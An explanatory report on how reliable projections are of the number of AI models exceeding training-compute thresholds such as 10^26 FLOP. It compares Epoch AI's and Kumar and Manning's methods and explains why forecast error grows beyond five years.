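# How reliable multi-year projections of AI model counts are, and why they weaken beyond five years

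## What is an AI model count, and what is said about projecting it past 2030?

An AI model count is the number of AI models that developers have trained with more than a given amount of computing power. Some laws use such an amount to decide which models to regulate, so lawmakers and regulators have a practical interest in how many models will pass it in three or five years. There was very little work on the question until 2025, when two detailed projections came out within weeks of each other. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected counts to the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, projected that by 2030 more than 200 models would exceed the higher of the two amounts that lawmakers had then chosen.

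An appendix to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls its projection of model counts "less reliable past a five-year horizon (2030)", for two reasons. The first is that extrapolating a past trend becomes less accurate the further into the future it goes. The second is that the evidence behind the projection is stronger in the short term, particularly the evidence that developers can keep scaling up their training runs through to 2030. Whether these reasons hold, and how much reliability is lost, depends a good deal on what is being counted.

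### Compute, thresholds and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is slightly wider and covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres driven, and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Because the amounts are huge, people write them as powers of ten. Each step up, such as from 10^25 to 10^26, is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude.

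Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so others have to estimate it. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields in its database, works through an example for Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. The model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours, each chip can do about 312 trillion operations per second, and Epoch assumes that training ran at 40% of that speed, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%.

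Few models are as well documented as Llama 2. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their likely error. "Confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A model with a "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be below 10^25 or above 10^26, so even the count of existing models is partly an estimate.

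A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a model is counted or regulated. The frontier is the training compute of the largest training run to date. Epoch's database uses "frontier model" more loosely, for any model that was among the top five by compute when it was released. In Epoch's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Two months later, Kumar and Manning, working from Epoch's estimates, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26.

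Training compute at the frontier has grown by a factor of four to five a year over the past decade. At 4.6 times a year, the rate that Epoch uses, it rises tenfold in about eighteen months. A fixed threshold that includes only the largest one or two models today will therefore soon include many. A frontier-relative threshold is instead set as a fraction of the largest training run, so it rises as that run grows. Kumar and Manning also study a threshold of this kind, which includes every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run.

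### The laws that use these numbers

The main fixed threshold in force comes from the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In early 2025, the European Commission noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

Each model in the class creates work for its provider and for the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may also argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission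 must decide whether to accept the argument. Kumar and Manning warn that a government which underestimates how many models will be in the class may fail to build the capacity to apply its own rules, or may burden far more companies than it meant to.

The threshold in the Commission's copy of the Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, is still 10^25. The same article obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission seems to have considered doing so, since an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an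 update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The stakes have been higher since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine providers of general-purpose models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

In the United States, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework shortly before leaving office. This export-control rule placed requirements on "controlled models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning counted models above 10^26 with this rule in mind. In May 2025, a few weeks after they published, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. A count of models above 10^26 therefore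 still has some legal relevance, but for a different reason than when the projections were made.

The number of models above a compute threshold can also differ from the number a regulator has to deal with. Kumar and Manning list reasons why the count could be too high. For example, neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model available only in China. They were also unsure whether the EU rules would cover image and video generators, or models released before August 2025. The Commission's FAQ has since settled most of this. Models that generate images or video from text normally count as general-purpose models (the indicative minimum is 10^23 FLOP), and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The count could also be too low, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and projections of compute can't account for such decisions.

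### What counts as one model

A count can be cumulative, covering every model so far, or yearly, covering only new releases. For *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, 42 of which had come out in 2023. A cumulative count can't go down, but a yearly count would drop to zero if developers released nothing that year. Epoch's headline figure for 2030 is cumulative, but Epoch tested its method on yearly counts, so the size of the error in those tests doesn't directly show how far off the headline figure could be.

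Epoch counts a base model and everything built on it as a single model. Most well-known models go through a first large training run on text and then through post-training, a second stage that can include reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. One first run can be the base for many post-trained models. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier model V3, so Epoch counts the two as one. Epoch does this because variants are numerous and hard to track, though it concedes that some could be significant in their own right. In November 2026, 709 of the 3,731 models in its database had an entry for the base model they were fine-tuned from.

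Epoch's footnote on how the EU counts modified models is out of date. It says that EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than one-third of the original training compute, which would make Epoch's definition narrower than the law's. In the final guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) issued in July, this rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that anything the original provider does to its own model after the first run counts as part of the same model and never creates a new one.

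Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company then uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of the original compute, to modify it. There are now two models with two providers. If the original developer makes the same changes with the same compute, there is still one model. (Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models with systemic risk.) On this reading, the EU would also count R1 and V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made both. Epoch's way of counting is therefore closer to the EU's than its footnote suggests. The two still differ on heavy modification by anyone other than the original developer, which the Commission expects to be rare. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

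### Which models get into the data

Both projections rest on the same source, Epoch's list of notable models. To get on the list in spring 2025 a model had to meet at least one of five criteria:

- more than 1,000 citations
- a training cost of over $1 million
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- clear historical significance

A model also needs a compute estimate before it can be placed above or below a threshold, and this requirement excludes many models. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific estimate. Epoch built its projection from models like those 84, about a quarter of the known models, and says the true total at that level could be four or more times its figure.

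Near the frontier the problem mostly goes away, because a very large training run is expensive enough to be notable automatically and usually makes the news. A model at 10^26 was close to the frontier in 2025, but if the frontier grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, it will be about 2,000 times higher after five years. In 2030, 10^26 would then be at least as far below the leading models as 10^23 was in 2025. So the figure of "over 200" for 2030 may leave out a large share of the models above 10^26, even if every trend behind it holds.

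Some models are missing from counts for other reasons. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 86 models that might have been above 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had not released enough detail to tell. That list was longer than their list of confirmed models. Companies may also train large models without ever announcing them, and nobody knows how many.

The database's criteria have also changed. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model needed either more than 5,000 citations or a cost above the greater of $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, for example, the threshold would be $5 million. This hardly matters for frontier models, but for models well below the frontier, the 2025 projections and the current list cover somewhat different populations.

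Counts for the most recent years also start out too low. Epoch aims to add prominent models within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months, and a model that qualifies only through citations may take years to collect enough of them. In the data behind the 2025 projection, the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch thinks most of the fall is reporting lag, because in a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall began in an earlier year, whereas a real decline would have begun in the same year in both copies. Epoch allows that part of the fall may be real, and developers have been publishing fewer details. Kumar and Manning handled the lag by leaving out 2024 and fitting their model to 2017–2023. The lag also affects any attempt to score the projections now, since a count for 2026 taken in December 2026 will almost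 certainly be too low.

### Five years and 2030

In its warning, Epoch treats a five-year horizon and the year 2030 as the same thing. They nearly were in May 2025, but a horizon is the time between the date of a forecast and the date it is about. As of December 2026, the start of 2030 is just over three years away, and a five-year horizon extends to the end of 2031.

This matters because only one of Epoch's two reasons depends on when the forecast is made. Projections lose accuracy with distance, so a forecaster who started afresh in December 2026, with newer data, could look as far as late 2031 before reaching the distance that worried Epoch. The evidence about scaling, however, concerns whether developers can continue the trend until 2030, and it will stop there until someone extends it. The old projection's figure for 2030 also remains a guess made five years ahead unless someone reruns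 the projection with newer data.

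## How are future model counts calculated?

To project model counts, researchers estimate how much compute developers will use for training and how they will divide it among models, then count the models above a threshold. For high thresholds, there are too few past counts to extrapolate, since the first model above 10^26 FLOP came out only a few months before the main projections. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run of each future year and places all other models below it, while Kumar and Manning start from the total compute of all training runs and divide it among models.

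### Epoch AI's method

Epoch's calculation has six inputs:

- investment in the largest training run, which Epoch measures as the purchase price of the chips, servers, switches and cables in its computing cluster
- hardware price-performance, or how many FLOP per second a dollar of that hardware delivers
- the duration of the largest training run
- the total number of notable models that developers release each year
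- the number of models near the frontier, which for Epoch means more than 10% of the compute of the largest run
- the historical distribution of compute over models

Investment times price-performance (speed per dollar) gives the speed of the cluster, and speed times duration gives the compute of the largest run. For the start of 2025, Epoch puts the investment at about $3 billion, roughly what the leading clusters cost at the time. xAI trained Grok-3 on one that cost an estimated $4 billion. The reference chip, Nvidia's H100, costs between $24,000 and $48,000 including its share of the servers and networking. At the midpoint of $36,000, $3 billion buys about 83,000 of them. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers. If training runs at half that speed, the cluster performs 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP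 over 100 days, Epoch's starting value for duration. The chip figures are for mid-2023, and Epoch assumes that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed each year, so the result for early 2025 is a little over 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

All three factors then grow. Price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year because chips get about 1.4 times faster but slightly more expensive. Growth in duration is less certain. Competition pushes developers to release models often, which could keep runs at 100 days, but runs have been getting longer, and Epoch thinks they could eventually last about nine months. Its median estimate is that duration grows about 13% a year. Investment roughly triples every year. Multiplying these rates gives 3 × 1.3 × 1.13, or about 4.4, which is close to the historical growth of 4.6 times a year in training compute. The two figures are close by construction, because Epoch calculated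 investment growth by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in the other two factors. So in the median scenario the largest run is meant to continue the historical trend, and the breakdown is useful mainly for asking what would happen if investment fell short.

The investment figure for 2030 doesn't quite fit this trend. If $3 billion triples every year, it reaches about $730 billion after five years, but Epoch's median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Reaching $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3 times a year, and with Epoch's other rates unchanged, the largest training run would then grow 3.4 times a year instead of 4.6. Part of the gap arises because Epoch lowered the 2030 figure from about $300 billion after checking how much electricity its projected training runs would need. Over five years, the two growth rates lead to largest runs that differ by a factor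 of about 4.5. That difference matters a good deal for counts at 10^28 FLOP but much less at 10^26, which is far below the largest run in either case by then.

Epoch AI's more recent estimates of these rates are somewhat higher. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

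Epoch estimates the sizes of the models below the largest run from how developers spread compute over models in the past. It fits a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, takes each model's distance from the line and rescales the distances so that the largest run equals 1. This gives the typical sizes of models as fractions of the largest run. A few models are close to the frontier and many are far below it. Epoch then adjusts the top of the distribution to match the number of near-frontier models in the scenario, without changing the total number of models.

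Suppose that in some future year the largest run uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP and developers release 100 notable models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 0.5% of the largest run. If 60 of the 100 models use more than that, the year adds 60 to the cumulative count of models above the threshold. Epoch draws the models at random from the distribution rather than taking a percentage directly from it, but the idea is the same.

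As frontier training compute grows, a fixed threshold falls lower in the distribution of new models until nearly all of them exceed it. The count of models above the threshold therefore grows faster for some years, but it can never add more models than are released. Epoch expects about 61 notable models with a known compute figure in 2025 and 18% more each year after that, for a total of about 435 from 2025 to the end of 2029. Epoch's median projection of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP is more than half of that total.

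### Epoch's three scenarios

Epoch repeats the calculation for three scenarios, which differ in investment, the number of models per year and how many models are near the frontier. The other three inputs are the same in each scenario, and their uncertainty produces the 80% intervals around each scenario's counts.

| Value for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
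| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Cumulative models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends in compute and the number of models. The number of notable models grows by 18% a year and the number of near-frontier models by 11%, so compute becomes slightly less concentrated at the top.

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, which cost on the order of $10 billion each, and investment then levels off at $30 billion. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and the number of notable models grows by three or four a year instead of by a percentage. Epoch admits that low investment and high concentration won't necessarily occur together, but it combined them to get the lowest count. The count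 still reaches 61. A $30 billion cluster costs ten times as much as the leading clusters of early 2025, and chips keep improving in every scenario, so the largest training run far exceeds 10^26.

In the aggressive scenario, investors are convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. They pay for a $1 trillion cluster, and many companies train models near the frontier. Epoch assumes that the apparent fall in notable models since 2021 is entirely due to reporting lag, and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021. It keeps near-frontier models at 18% of the total, a share it chose mainly for consistency with an earlier forecast by its staff.

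Epoch also based its scenarios partly on staff opinion. In March 2025, 13 employees gave their medians and their 10th and 90th percentiles for investment in 2028 and for the number of near-frontier models in 2027, and the scenarios roughly follow their average answers. The scenarios are therefore reasonable summaries of what informed people expected at the time. But the gap between the conservative and aggressive counts partly reflects judgement, and Epoch gives no probability that the true count will fall between them.

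The scenarios differ more at higher thresholds. The median count at 10^27 FLOP runs about a year behind the count at 10^26, but still passes 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median scenario and 2029 in the conservative one.

### Kumar and Manning's method

Kumar and Manning project that total AI compute, which includes training, research experiments and running finished models for users, will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assign 30 to 40% of each year's total to training models that developers will release.

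Both steps draw on Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4 times a year, with about 40% going to training runs until 2027. Kumar and Manning's total, however, covers the whole field. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, to grow only 2.25 times a year, because each year chips become about 1.35 times as efficient and factories make about 1.65 times as many. The leading company's compute grows faster because its share of the stock also grows about 1.5 times a year.

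Over four years, growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies compute by about 280, while growth of 2.25 times a year multiplies it by about 26. The worldwide rate is probably too low for counting large models, because the companies that train them have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. A study by Josh You, listed on Epoch AI's *Publications* page in November 2026, found that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. A dollar also buys more compute each year, so a rate of 4.1 looks realistic for the leaders, at least for now. But as Epoch AI pointed out in 2026, once a few companies hold most of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how fast total production grows, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

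The training share of 30 to 40% looks too high if it means only the final runs of released models. Dean calls that part of his forecast a "best guess", and his 40% includes attempts at next-generation models, some of which may never come out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. The rest of the spending paid for things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

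These percentages leave out the compute used to run models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models in 2024, on top of about $5 billion for R&D, so final training runs were only about 7% of the total. Their share of FLOP is higher than their share of spending, because chips stand idle less during final runs than during experiments. But the FLOP share would have to be four or five times the spending share to match Kumar and Manning's range.

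Overestimating the share doesn't necessarily mean overestimating the count. If a forecaster works out total AI compute from the known compute of released models, and the share is wrong by the same factor every year, the error cancels out. A change in the share over time would affect the count. Dean expects training runs to fall to 20% of the leading company's compute by the end of 2027, as the company puts more into research experiments.

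### How Kumar and Manning divide the compute

Kumar and Manning use a simple formula to turn a pool of training compute into a list of models:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size, measured by training compute, as a fraction of the largest model's, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. A higher exponent k means that more of the compute goes to large models and that there are fewer small ones. For example, models up to half the size of the largest use half of all training compute if k is 1, but only a quarter if k is 2, since 0.5 squared is 0.25.

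The formula only gives model sizes relative to the largest model, so Kumar and Manning also need the largest model's size. They set it using the largest-model share, the fraction of the year's training compute that goes into the single largest run. In their toy example, raising this share from 5% to 50% reduces the number of models from 224 to 20, with the same total compute.

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand with k equal to 1. If total training compute is 100 units and the largest model's share is 5%, that model uses 5 units. Under the formula, models that use between 0.5 and 5 units account for 90 of the 100 units. They average just under 2 units each, so there are about 46 of them. The next band down, from 0.05 to 0.5 units, gets only 9 units, but its models use a tenth as much compute on average, so it also contains about 46. Five such bands contain about 230 models.

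If the largest model's share is 50%, that model uses 50 units. The top band's 90 units are split among models that use between 5 and 50 units each, or almost 20 on average. That is enough for only four or five models, so five bands hold about 23. The totals for the two shares are close to Kumar and Manning's 224 and 20. A share ten times larger makes every model ten times larger, so the same compute is enough for about a tenth as many.

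A threshold complicates this. Concentrating compute makes models fewer but bigger, so it raises the count while the threshold is near the frontier and lowers it later. If the year's total training compute is ten times the threshold, a largest-model share of 5% leaves even the largest model at half the threshold, so no models count. A share of 50% puts the largest model at five times the threshold, and about three models count. Once total compute has grown to a hundred times the threshold, about 32 models count with a share of 5% and about 8 with a share of 50%.

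Kumar and Manning run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the median. They expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

### The two projections side by side

Epoch projects 80 models above 10^26 FLOP "by 2028", and Kumar and Manning project 81 by the end of 2028. These figures are close but apply to dates a year apart, because Epoch counts models up to the start of each year. Epoch's summary gives about 30 models "by the start of 2027" and over 200 "by the start of 2030", and its newsletter uses the same wording. With the dates aligned, the medians for the cumulative number of models above 10^26 FLOP are as follows.

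| Date | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 / start of 2026 | about 10 | 7 |
| End of 2026 / start of 2027 | about 30 | 24 |
| End of 2027 / start of 2028 | about 80 | 47 |

Epoch's figure is higher at every date, and 1.7 times as high by the last one. The gap probably keeps growing after that. If Epoch's count rises smoothly from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030, it will be around 140 to 160 when Kumar and Manning's reaches 81.

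Both projections use Epoch's database, so the difference must come from the methods. Part of it seems to be that the largest run is smaller in Kumar and Manning's projection. Their median count of models above 10^26 rises by 17 in 2026, and they expect 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. These numbers are so similar that the bottom of that order of magnitude must be close to 10^26, and the largest run roughly 10^27 or a little above. This estimate is approximate, because medians of different quantities don't have to fit together exactly. Epoch's inputs put the largest run of mid-2026 several times higher, at about 3 to 5 × 10^27. One likely reason is that Kumar and Manning's data stop before the very large runs of 2024 and 2025. The total compute in their projection also grows slightly more slowly than Epoch's frontier.

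Kumar and Manning have more models near the frontier than Epoch does, which has the opposite effect. Epoch's median scenario has 11 in 2030, which implies only six or seven in 2025 if the number grows by 11% a year. Epoch's higher frontier and its smaller number of models near that frontier partly offset each other, which helps explain why the counts for the first two dates are so similar.

The methods also treat the number of models differently. Epoch projects it separately, from its own trend, so extra investment makes models larger but doesn't add more of them. Kumar and Manning instead derive the number from the available compute and how they divide it, so a developer that puts more compute into one huge run leaves less for everyone else. Neither method is quite realistic, since real developers may respond to extra money by training larger models, more models or both.

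All of Kumar and Manning's medians are well inside the range of Epoch's scenarios, which runs from about 10 to about 80 models at the start of 2027. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence that the counts are, because the two projections share their data and assume similar growth in compute. If the data or the growth assumption is wrong, both projections will be wrong in the same direction.

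### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested which inputs its counts depend on by raising each from a low value to a high one, with the others fixed, and recording the relative change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

For the first few years, the number of models near the frontier matters most. In 2025 a model had to be close to the frontier to exceed 10^26, so a world with ten frontier developers has far more models above that threshold than a world with three. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because the largest run is so far above 10^26 in all three scenarios that most of the models over the threshold are far from the frontier.

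The projected counts depend on the historical distribution of compute. Epoch compared the distributions from 2010 and 2017, whose shapes were particularly different, and found that the choice between them can change the counts by up to a factor of two. Epoch pooled all the years because it saw no clear trend in the shape over time, but developers in a given future year could easily spread their compute differently from the average.

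Investment affects the counts less than the wide range of scenarios for 2030, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, would suggest. Epoch's results at different thresholds help explain why. Cutting the compute of every training run by a factor of ten has the same effect on a count as raising the threshold by a factor of ten. In the median scenario, raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 lowers the count for 2030 from 235 to a little over 100, so a tenfold error in compute would change the count by only about a factor of two. Chip efficiency and the duration of training runs matter even less, because Epoch is less uncertain about them than about investment.

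The count of models above 10^26 FLOP depends more each year on how many notable models are released and less on how large they are, because a model of that size will be about average by 2030. The yearly number of notable models is also one of the least certain figures in the data because of reporting lag. These sensitivity results are specific to the 10^26 threshold. A threshold of 10^28 will be at the frontier in the late 2020s, as 10^26 was in 2025, so a count at that level depends much more on investment and on how many developers can keep up with the leader.

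The number of notable models with a known compute figure also can't keep growing by 18% a year for long after 2030. There were 44 such models in 2023, out of 70 notable models in total, and the total has grown by only 12% a year. Epoch extends both trends to 2030 and gets 140 models with a known compute figure out of 155 in total. If the trends continued, the models with a known compute figure would outnumber all notable models by about 2032, which is impossible. The median scenario's 162 models in 2030 already exceed the projected total of 155.

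## Why does the error grow with the horizon, and for which counts?

Projections of model counts become less accurate further into the future because random shocks accumulate, a small mistake in the growth rate compounds, curves that fit the past about equally well diverge, and the trend has more time to break. All of these make it harder to predict how large future training runs will be or how many models developers will release. The resulting errors are much larger for some counts than for others, and they differ greatly between a threshold near the frontier and one far below it.

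### How random shocks add up

Training compute at the frontier doesn't grow by exactly the same factor every year, because a company may finish a huge cluster early or new chips may arrive late. How much these surprises matter to a forecast depends on whether their effects last. If compute always returned to a fixed trend line, a delay this year would make no difference to the figure five years from now. If growth instead continues from the level compute has reached, the delay still affects that figure, and so do any surprises in the years between.

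Statisticians call a process of the second kind a random walk with drift. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels, and worked out how the error of such forecasts grows. The same mathematics applies to anything that changes by a roughly constant factor each year, which can include counts of AI models.

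Let y be the logarithm of the largest run's training compute. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each year

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly growth, and n is that year's random shock, which averages zero and has variance K². The shocks in different years are independent. The forecaster knows this year's y but has to estimate μ, and does so by averaging the last m yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times that average to this year's y. The forecast then misses by

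error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of τ shocks has variance τK². The estimate of μ is an average of m independent changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so these two variances also add up:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

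The τ in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks and would be there even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate and shrinks as the forecaster gets more data. At short horizons the shocks dominate, and the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so forecasting four times as far ahead only doubles it. The two terms are equal when τ = m, which means the horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Well beyond that point, the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

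Suppose there are ten years of data and a typical yearly shock changes compute by a factor of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. The forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.9 after two years, 3 after five and 6 after ten.

The real errors are probably larger. The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same m changes, and Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is about 1.3 with ten yearly changes and 2 with five. Bad years also tend to follow one another, which makes the errors larger than they would be if shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to match the errors in their data, and it seems likely for AI too, since a shortage of chips or electricity can easily last more than a year.

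When a forecaster averages yearly changes, the intermediate years cancel out and only the first and last values determine the growth rate. Overestimating the latest training run therefore makes both the forecast's starting point and its growth rate too high. With ten years of data, overestimating that run by a factor of 3, the limit of what Epoch calls a "confident" estimate, makes the forecast too high by a factor of 3.7 after two years, 5.2 after five and 9 after ten. Fitting a trend line to all the years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

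Good figures for the latest training runs are also getting scarce. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress and found no training compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private). These 19 included every closed system in the audit released in 2026.

### How a wrong growth rate compounds

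Suppose two forecasters agree on the size of today's largest training run, but one expects compute to grow threefold each year and the other fivefold. After two years their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8, which is less than the uncertainty in many estimates of existing models. After five years they differ by a factor of 13, and after ten by a factor of 165.

Disagreements of this size are realistic, since Kumar and Manning had to reconcile two growth rates that were even further apart. The total compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023, whereas Dean's forecast implied a factor of 3.4. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight to arrive at 4.1, and they say the weighting is subjective. Over their four-year projection, the two original rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of almost 12.

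Past growth at the frontier is known a little more precisely. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year for language models has a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Even if the true rate is in that interval and never changes, projections from the high and low ends differ by a factor of 2.3 after two years, 7.6 after five and 58 after ten. More data would narrow the interval, but each year adds only one more year of data, and the oldest data come from a very different industry.

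### Exponential growth or a straight line

The error formula is valid only if the forecaster has picked the right kind of curve, and it isn't clear which kind is right for the number of notable models released each year. Epoch AI's median scenario uses an exponential, which reaches 162 models in 2030, and its conservative scenario uses a straight line, which reaches 68.

The straight line fits the data for 2010–2024 better. Epoch compared the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the line scored 59 while the exponential scored 71. Epoch calls the line's advantage slight, although by the usual rule of thumb a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence.

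Epoch still used the exponential for its median scenario, for two reasons. If the data start in 2000, the exponential wins by 112 to 124, the same margin by which it loses when they start in 2010. The number of AI publications has also grown exponentially, and one would expect the number of notable models to grow with the field.

Neither reason settles whether growth is exponential or linear. There were few notable models in the early 2000s, so including those years adds a long flat stretch to the start of the series. A curve that starts flat and then rises will fit that better than a line, whatever the shape of recent growth. But the reporting lag makes counts for the last few years look too low, which favours the line. Exponential growth is a reasonable central assumption, but it is hard to call linear growth unlikely.

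The choice between the exponential and the line matters more the further ahead one looks. The 2030 figures imply that the exponential is about 1.7 times as high as the line in 2027 and 2.4 times as high in 2030. If both curves continued to 2035, the exponential would reach about 370 models a year and the line about 85, a more than fourfold difference. The higher figure would also require the total number of notable models to grow faster than it has so far. The data up to 2024 can't rule out either curve, and by the time new data can, a forecast for 2030 won't be very useful.

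### Breaks in the trend

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, after which the old rate no longer applies. Suppose, for illustration, that each year has a 10% chance of a break. The chance of getting through two years without one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one break is 19%. That chance rises to 41% over five years and 65% over ten.

A break in the trend also causes a larger error the longer ago it happened. If growth in training compute falls from 4.6 times a year to 2.3 times a year after the first year of a projection, the largest run will be half as large as projected at the end of the second year. It will be one-sixteenth as large as projected at the end of the fifth year, and about one five-hundredth at the end of the tenth.

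Economic forecasts sometimes turn out much worse than a model's past performance would suggest. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, concluded that the main cause is a location shift, which the Economics Observatory describes as an unexpected change in the average value of the data. The term also covers a change in the long-run growth rate (Clements and Hendry, 2010, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*), so it would include a lasting slowdown in the growth of training compute.

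One of their simulations shows how much more harmful these shifts are than other changes. They generated data for two variables that influence each other. Then they changed all the equations' coefficients by 30 to 100 times the size of a typical random error, but kept the variables' long-run averages the same. The new data looked almost identical to the old. When they shifted only the averages, by three times the size of a typical error, the data moved to a clearly different level and stayed there. A forecaster who still used the old averages would have been wrong in the same direction every time.

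Something similar happened to a model of M1, a measure of the British money supply that includes cash and current accounts. The model had worked well for almost a decade, but in 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people a reason to keep more money in them. The model kept forecasting falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes were outside the 95% intervals of its one-quarter-ahead forecasts. No test on the earlier data could have revealed the problem, because the change came later. A long and stable trend in training compute is likewise good evidence about the process that produced it, but weak evidence about whether that process will last.

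Extrapolation can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks in technology costs aren't large and common enough to prevent useful forecasting, even though their data also contain several clear breaks.

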